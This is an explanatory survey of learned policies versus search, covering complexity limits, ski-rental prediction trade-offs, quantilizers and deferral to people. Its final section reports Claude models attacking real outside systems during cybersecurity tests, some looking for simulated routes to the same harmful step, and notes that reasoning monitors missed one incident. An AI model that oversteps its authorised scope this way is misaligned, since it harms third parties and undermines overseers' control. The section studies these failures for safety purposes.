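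Hirahara and Santhanam (2022), in *Errorless Versus Error-Prone Average-Case Complexity*, study when a general procedure can convert an error-prone heuristic into an errorless one. They connect this question to instance checkers, programs that query a possibly faulty solver and, with high probability, return either the correct answer or a warning. For NP-complete problems, the hardest problems whose solutions a program can check quickly, they prove that one kind of conversion exists exactly when an average-case version of such a checker exists. Whether NP-complete problems have instance checkers was then a long-standing open question. They also study a more restricted class, in which every "yes" and every "no" has exactly one short proof. They prove that if every problem in this class has an efficient error-prone method, every problem in it also has an efficient errorless one.

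There may be no general way to convert error-prone methods for NP-complete problems into errorless ones. In *Finding Errorless Pessiland in Error-Prone Heuristica*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2022) constructed a hypothetical setting in which programs can consult a special source of answers. There, every problem in NP has an efficient error-prone method, but some have no efficient errorless one. Any proof that efficient error-prone methods for NP guarantee efficient errorless ones must therefore use an argument that fails in this setting.

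Liu and Pass (2023), in *Toward Basing Cryptography on the Hardness of EXP*, show how much can depend on whether a method may err. They study the problem of measuring how compactly a program can describe a string. If the problem is hard on average even for methods that may err, there are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as cryptography requires. Hardness for errorless methods alone implies only that some problems solvable in exponential time have no efficient randomized algorithm, a much weaker statement.

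A method's δ may also be small on one distribution and large on another. Bogdanov and Trevisan describe a distribution, weighted towards inputs with short descriptions, on which doing well on average is as hard as doing well on every input. For any method, "the first input of length n on which this method fails" is a short description, so the distribution gives that input a noticeable probability and the method's failure rate can't be very small. So if every problem in NP had a method that was efficient on average for every distribution, P would equal NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly could also be solved quickly.

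The 2ⁿ in the cost formula is the price of trying every combination, and better algorithms exist for some problems. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which had implied that satisfiability problems need exponential time in the worst case. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new running time as roughly

2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n))),

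apart from a polynomial factor, when each condition involves at most a fixed number of variables. This eventually grows more slowly than any exponential 2^(cn). Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported a simpler refutation a month later. However, Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the OpenAI paper's own settings that its algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large, so the result doesn't make the fallback cheaper in practice.

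### Hedging against a wrong policy

A system that can't tell in advance whether its policy will succeed can still limit how much compute it wastes. Suppose each attempt by the policy takes one unit of compute, and an exhaustive search takes b units and always succeeds. The system can check each attempt exactly, but it doesn't know how many attempts the policy will need. If it knew, it would use whichever method took less compute.

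This is mathematically the same as the ski-rental problem, which *Algorithms with Predictions* (Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii, 2020) uses to explain how an algorithm can benefit from a prediction that may be wrong. A skier can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for $b, without knowing how many days she will ski. If she rents for b days and then buys, she never pays more than twice the lowest possible cost. Similarly, a system that makes b attempts before switching to exhaustive search never uses more than twice the minimum computation.

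Now suppose a learned model predicts the number of days. If the skier simply trusts it, a prediction of a short season can lead her to keep renting through a very long one, and there is no limit to how much she can overpay. Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii describe a compromise with a parameter λ between 0 and 1:

1. If the model predicts more than b days, she buys on day λb.
2. Otherwise, she rents and buys only if the season reaches day b/λ.

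Her cost is then at most 1 + λ times the minimum if the prediction is exactly right, and at most 1 + 1/λ times the minimum no matter how wrong it is.

| λ | Highest cost ratio if the prediction is right | Highest cost ratio if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no trust) | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |

If skis cost $100 to buy and $1 a day to rent, and λ is 0.5, the skier buys on day 50 when the model predicts a long season. In a long season she spends $149, when the least she could have spent is $100. If the season ends on day 50, she also spends $149, but renting throughout would have cost $50.

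A system that chooses λ has to estimate how reliable its predictions are. If a prediction is right with probability q and wrong otherwise, the average of the two limits, weighted by these probabilities, is below 2 only when q is above 1/(1 + λ). With λ at 0.2, predictions must be right more than 83% of the time. If they are right 90% of the time, the best λ is 1/3, which gives an average limit of 1.6. If accuracy then falls to 50% on unfamiliar inputs and λ stays the same, the average limit rises to about 2.7, which is worse than the limit of 2 without predictions.

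No deterministic rule can avoid this trade-off. Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, give a short proof. Suppose the model predicts a very long season and the rule tells the skier to buy on day t. If the prediction is right, she spends t − 1 + b, so keeping within 1 + λ times the minimum requires t to be at most λb + 1. But the season might end on day t, when renting throughout would have cost only t. The ratio is then

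(t − 1 + b) / t,

which is at least about 1 + 1/λ when b is large. The skier has to commit before she can tell which case she is in.

Choosing the day at random lowers the expected cost but doesn't remove the trade-off. Wei and Zhang prove that for large b the best randomized rules have expected ratios of λ/(1 − e^(−λ)) with a correct prediction and 1/(1 − e^(−λ)) in the worst case. At λ = 0.5, these ratios are about 1.27 and 2.54.

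In some other problems, relying on a prediction risks little extra work. To find an entry in a sorted list, a program can start at the predicted position, take steps of doubling size until it passes the entry, and then search the interval in between. Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii show that this takes about 2 log₂ η comparisons if the prediction is off by η places. In a list of a million entries, where binary search takes about 20 comparisons, this method takes about six when the prediction is off by eight places and about 40 with the worst prediction. The mixed policy in Levin tree search has a similar safeguard, since averaging the learned policy with a uniform one gives a limit at most twice the better of their two separate limits.

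### When a prediction is almost right

The limit of 1 + λ applies when the prediction is exactly right, but learned predictions are usually a little off. In *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, Benomar and Perchet (2025) study brittle algorithms, whose performance can worsen to the worst-case limit with even a tiny prediction error.

One example is searching for an object on a long line without knowing which direction to take. Without a prediction, the best deterministic method is to alternate between the two directions, doubling the distance each time, so that the searcher walks at most nine times the distance to the object. With a prediction of the object's position, the searcher can adjust these trips so that one of them ends exactly there. The searcher then walks at most three times the distance to the object if the prediction is right, and still at most nine times if it is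 wrong.

Suppose the object is predicted to be 100 metres to the right but is actually 10 centimetres further on. The searcher walks about 200 metres on earlier, shorter trips, then 100 metres to the right, and turns back just before reaching the object. The searcher then returns to the start, walks 200 metres to the left and back, and finds the object on the next trip to the right. The total is about 900 metres, compared with 300 if the object had been exactly where predicted.

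Benomar and Perchet fix this by adding a random extra distance to the prediction, so the searcher usually goes somewhat past the predicted place. This worsens performance somewhat when the prediction is exact but protects against small errors. With one setting, the expected ratio is at most 4 when the prediction is exact and 4.24 when it is 1% too short, and the worst case is still 9.

For ski rental, Benomar and Perchet show that a rule can respond more gradually to prediction errors without changing either of the two limits. However, the smoothest rule does worse on average if the prediction leads to the right decision with some fixed probability. No single rule is best for perfect predictions, slightly wrong ones, completely wrong ones and the typical mixture, so designers have to choose which of these to prepare for.

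### What the worst-case limits rule out

If the best answer takes too long to find, a system might settle for one that is guaranteed to be nearly as good. For many problems, such guarantees can only be so strong. The Max Cut problem, for example, asks how to divide the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Assigning nodes at random cuts half of the links on average. The best known method guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum. It uses semidefinite programming to solve an easier version of the problem, in which the nodes are placed on a high-dimensional sphere, and then splits the sphere in two.

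The Unique Games Conjecture, whose role Khot (2014) surveys in *Hardness of Approximation*, implies that this is the best possible. It concerns puzzles in which each constraint links two variables, so that the value of either determines the value of the other. If all the constraints can hold at once, a program can easily solve the puzzle by trying each value for one variable and following the consequences. According to the conjecture, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which 99% of the constraints can hold at once from those in which at most 1% can, meaning that a polynomial-time method for doing so would give one for every problem in NP.

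In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture, found by AI and certified by the proof checker Lean. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that this result makes many optimization problems NP-hard to approximate even slightly better than semidefinite programming does. Prasad Raghavendra had shown in 2008 that the conjecture, if true, would imply this for every problem of satisfying as many constraints as possible when each involves only a few variables. OpenAI also released proofs for Max Cut and these constraint problems that don't depend on the conjecture.

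Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee 88% of the maximum cut on every network. A trained policy combined with a polynomial amount of search is also a polynomial-time algorithm, so this limit applies to hybrids too. For some problems, even very loose approximations are NP-hard. Dor Minzer of MIT and two doctoral students posted a related proof in September 2026. According to *7年心血恐被AI抢先* (2026), on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), the proof implies that colouring a network so that linked nodes differ is NP-hard with any fixed number of colours, even if three would be enough. This would also apply to a hybrid allowed 1,000 colours.

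These theorems show only that every fast algorithm fails on some inputs. It may still succeed on most inputs, and on some unfamiliar ones. A network with a million nodes may be unlike anything in a policy's training data and still be easy to divide. If all its links run between two hidden groups, a program can find the perfect cut by putting one node in the first group, its neighbours in the second, their neighbours in the first, and so on.

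Whether typical inputs are hard is a separate question. Modern cryptography depends on problems that are hard on random inputs, so such problems probably exist. But Bogdanov and Trevisan review evidence that, under standard assumptions, certain common proof methods can't derive this kind of hardness from the worst-case hardness of NP-complete problems.

Many of the failures on unfamiliar positions in earlier sections had little to do with computational hardness, because an efficient method existed that the hybrid had not learned and its search did not find. A short calculation gives perfect play in Nim, amateurs can defend against the ring attack that beats KataGo, and the exact solver handles the Go endgames that KataGo never solved.

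## Does falling back to search make a system's behaviour harder to predict?

Falling back to search usually makes a system's individual actions harder to predict, because search can find actions that the policy would almost never take. The outcome may still be predictable. For example, we can be almost certain that Stockfish will beat a beginner without knowing which moves it will play. But that confidence depends on the search having the right objective and accurate predictions, and we can be least sure of this on unfamiliar inputs.

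### Search can depart further from past behaviour

Some AI safety researchers argue that search and learned policies carry different risks. A search picks whatever scores highest, so with enough compute it can depart arbitrarily far from anything the system has done before. Designers control it mainly through the objective. On an unfamiliar input, a learned policy tends to produce something similar to what it produced in training, whether or not that suits the situation, so designers can also influence it through the training data. These researchers expect a learned policy's behaviour to change more gradually than that of a search, and they think developers could partly characterise it before release.

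A search with unlimited compute would find the highest-scoring action, however strange. A policy trained to imitate a fixed set of solutions would at best reproduce the range of solutions in that set. Better training makes the policy less likely to take a harmful action if the set contains almost none, but more search makes the system more likely to find a harmful action that the objective wrongly rewards.

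A fallback design relies most on search in situations that training and testing rarely covered. Suppose a gate triggers search on 0.1% of test inputs but on 5% of inputs after release. A test with 10,000 inputs then produces about 9,990 answers from the policy and ten from search. If none is harmful, the developers can be 95% confident that the policy gives harmful answers less than 0.03% of the time. For search, they can only be 95% confident that the rate is below 26%.

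Developers can collect more data on the system's search behaviour by forcing it to search on every test input. But search often optimizes a learned value estimate or verifier, which may be accurate on those inputs and wrong on unfamiliar ones. KataGo's value network misjudges the ring attack even though it is good enough for superhuman play in normal games.

### Learned policies can also behave unexpectedly

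Critics reply that a learned policy can fail just as badly. Two policies that behave identically in training can differ by any amount on other inputs. Larger models trained on more data make predictably fewer errors on familiar inputs, but that trend is not enough to predict how they will behave on every kind of unfamiliar input.

Experience with language models supports this reply. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A language model's learned policy is therefore not a safe default on unfamiliar inputs. Longer reasoning may not be any safer, since it relies on the same network.

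How predictable a policy is also depends on how it was trained. A policy that imitated people may stay close to what people do, but one that imitated a search can reproduce the strange actions that the search found. For example, a language model trained to produce answers that a learned verifier scores highly can exploit the same errors as best-of-n search with that verifier, even though the model doesn't search when it answers.

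The two kinds of optimization are also hard to tell apart inside large networks. Language models can solve regression problems given in a prompt, possibly by internally improving an estimate step by step. Sceptics point out that one pass through a network has a fixed number of steps and no obvious way to explore a branching tree. Others answer that nobody knows what kinds of search such a network could learn. Purposeful behaviour doesn't show whether a network is searching, because a policy can appear to pursue a goal by repeating responses that worked in training.

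A reasoning model gets around the fixed number of steps by reading what it wrote earlier. People can read that text too, but it may omit much of the work. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, without writing out its reasoning, solves problems far better than earlier Claude models did.

Another objection is that search guided by a human-like prior may stay close to human behaviour, but the prior constrains the search less as computation increases. In best-of-n sampling, an answer can become at most n times as probable as it was under the policy, so the limit loosens as n grows. In AlphaZero's search, the prior's influence fades as visits accumulate. A fallback that adds search on unfamiliar inputs therefore makes behaviour on those inputs less tied to the prior, unless the designer sets a limit that holds however much the system computes.

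### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such a limit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with a program that is told to make money on the stock market and does not take into account whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a base distribution p(a) over actions, such as a model of what people would do. It ranks the actions by the objective and draws one at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. With q at 0.01, a simple version could sample 10,000 actions from p and pick one of the best 100 at random.

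No action can become more than 1/q times as probable as it was under p. Now let c(a) be any harm that the objective leaves out, with c(a) never below zero. Multiplying each action's probability by its harm and adding up gives

average harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · average harm under p.

The designer doesn't need to know what c is. Suppose people would take a certain disastrous action once in a million decisions, and the objective mistakenly ranks it first.

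| Rule | Average rank of the chosen action | Chance of the disastrous action |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate people (q = 1) | 50th percentile | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 95th percentile | 1 in 100,000 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 99.5th percentile | 1 in 10,000 |
| Always take the top action | The very top | Certain |

A quantilizer with q at 0.01 makes no action more than 100 times as likely as it was originally. Among all rules that keep to this limit, it gets the highest average score, because it gives the best actions as much probability as the limit allows. Best-of-100 also keeps to the limit, but its choice is on average at the 99.0th percentile, compared with the 99.5th for the quantilizer.

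The right q depends on how risky ordinary actions are. Let C be the average hidden harm under p, and let an action's score be its rank on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score minus the worst possible harm is then

1 − q/2 − C/q,

which is highest at q = √(2C), as long as this is at most 1. With C at 0.001, the best q is about 0.045 and the guaranteed value is 0.96. If people's usual actions are riskier in an unfamiliar situation and C rises to 0.1, the best q is about 0.45 and the guaranteed value falls to 0.55. Leaving q at 0.045 would reduce it to −1.26. A quantilizer should therefore optimize less where ordinary behaviour becomes riskier, whereas a fallback design optimizes more where the policy looks unreliable. If an input is unfamiliar in both respects, the two rules conflict.

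Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, argues that a quantilizer works best when some fairly common actions are much better than average. Otherwise, imitation is usually best. This excludes many cases in which search is most valuable, because the limit on how much a quantilizer can raise an action's probability restricts rare good actions as much as rare bad ones. In the earlier 20-step problem, a policy with a 0.3 probability of taking each correct step had about 3 chances in 100 billion of producing the whole solution. A quantilizer over whole solutions with q at 0.01 could raise this only to about 3 in a billion.

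Applying the limit to each step separately would let the system find that solution, but it would also remove most of the protection. With q = 0.1, a sequence of 20 steps could become up to 10²⁰ times as probable as before, so the system could combine ordinary steps into a very unusual plan. If the limit applied to complete plans instead, no plan could become more than ten times as probable.

The guarantee also depends on the base distribution. If a learned model of human behaviour wrongly gives the disastrous action a probability of 1 in 1,000, the chance that a quantilizer with q at 0.01 takes it rises to 1 in 10. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

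### Penalizing departures from the policy

A designer can also subtract a penalty for leaving the policy. If p is the policy's distribution and π the one that the search produces, the search maximizes

average of U(a) under π − β · Σₐ π(a) ln(π(a)/p(a)).

The sum is the earlier measure of how far a search has departed from its prior, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best distribution gives each action a probability proportional to

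p(a) · e^(U(a)/β).

Unlike a quantilizer, this rule responds to how much better an action scores. It can depart far from the policy for a large improvement and stay close when the options score about the same. But a large error in the score can also have a large effect. Suppose the disastrous action again has a prior of one in a million, its score is mistakenly 1, and every other action scores 0.5. The chance of choosing it is about 1 in 7,000 when β is 0.1 and about 1 in 50 when β is 0.05.

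If β stays at 0.1 and an unfamiliar input raises the mistaken score from 1 to 2, the chance rises to 77%. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 would keep it at 1 in 10,000, because it uses only the ranking. Designers can reduce the damage by capping the scores or by using a rule with a fixed limit on each answer's probability, such as the pessimistic selection described earlier. Either change makes the system less able to act on a large improvement that is real.

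### Stopping or asking a person

A system that judges its policy unreliable can stop or hand the decision to a person instead of searching. The earlier scoring rule gives 1 point for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for none, so the system should act only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. If it can ask someone who always knows the answer, with 0.2 points deducted for the delay and the person's time, it should act alone only above 96%. At 90%, acting alone scores 0.5 points on average and asking scores 0.8.

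Asking a person takes a lot of time when the warning signal is poor. At the error rates in the earlier confidence-score example, a system would refer 535 of every 10,000 inputs to a person, and only 40 of those would be unfamiliar. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 45 hours, and the system would still handle the other 60 unfamiliar inputs alone. The person may also be unable to judge an unusual plan, and then asking adds delay but little safety.

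Stopping isn't always harmless either. An aircraft close to landing can't stop, so its designers need a safe default action, such as climbing away from the runway. They also have to make sure this default works in situations they didn't foresee.

### Tests that reached real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. They had to weigh this claim against growing evidence that it was wrong. Anthropic had never tested models on a cybersecurity exercise that had both such mixed signals and no intended solution within its scope.

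In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, without the preceding history. The copies judged 79% of these results to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model clearly made this judgement in its written reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the copies answered a direct question while the original model only commented when it chose to. Still, the model could evidently recognise much of the evidence it discounted.

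The researchers went back to different points in the record and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it had committed to its plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and later almost to zero, before partly recovering. More computation therefore didn't reliably correct the early mistake. The model was reasoning from a growing record of its own decisions, much as a long chain of thought can repeat an error made near the start.

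When the researchers reran parts of the incident with stronger signs that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged this possibility more often but acted in much the same way. Telling the model explicitly that the target was real stopped it from carrying out the harmful step by its original route, but in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Reminding it which systems were in scope stopped it in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. A single instruction to stop in unfamiliar situations may therefore lose much of its effect during a long task.

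Other models failed differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded it was a replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped, but in most reruns it carried on.

These results support having a separate judge examine the evidence without seeing the model's own account of it. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which review written reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Other safeguards, including monitors that can block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour.

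The incidents don't show that explicit search caused the failures. The models reasoned and acted over many hours, but no experiment compared them with a policy that did less reasoning. The researchers also selected these runs because something had gone wrong, so the runs can't be used to estimate how often models misread an unfamiliar situation. It is also unclear what the models believed. In July, Anthropic suggested that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, but it later concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote.

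In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did this only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The lower rate is encouraging, but it can't show how often they would mistake a real system for a simulation.
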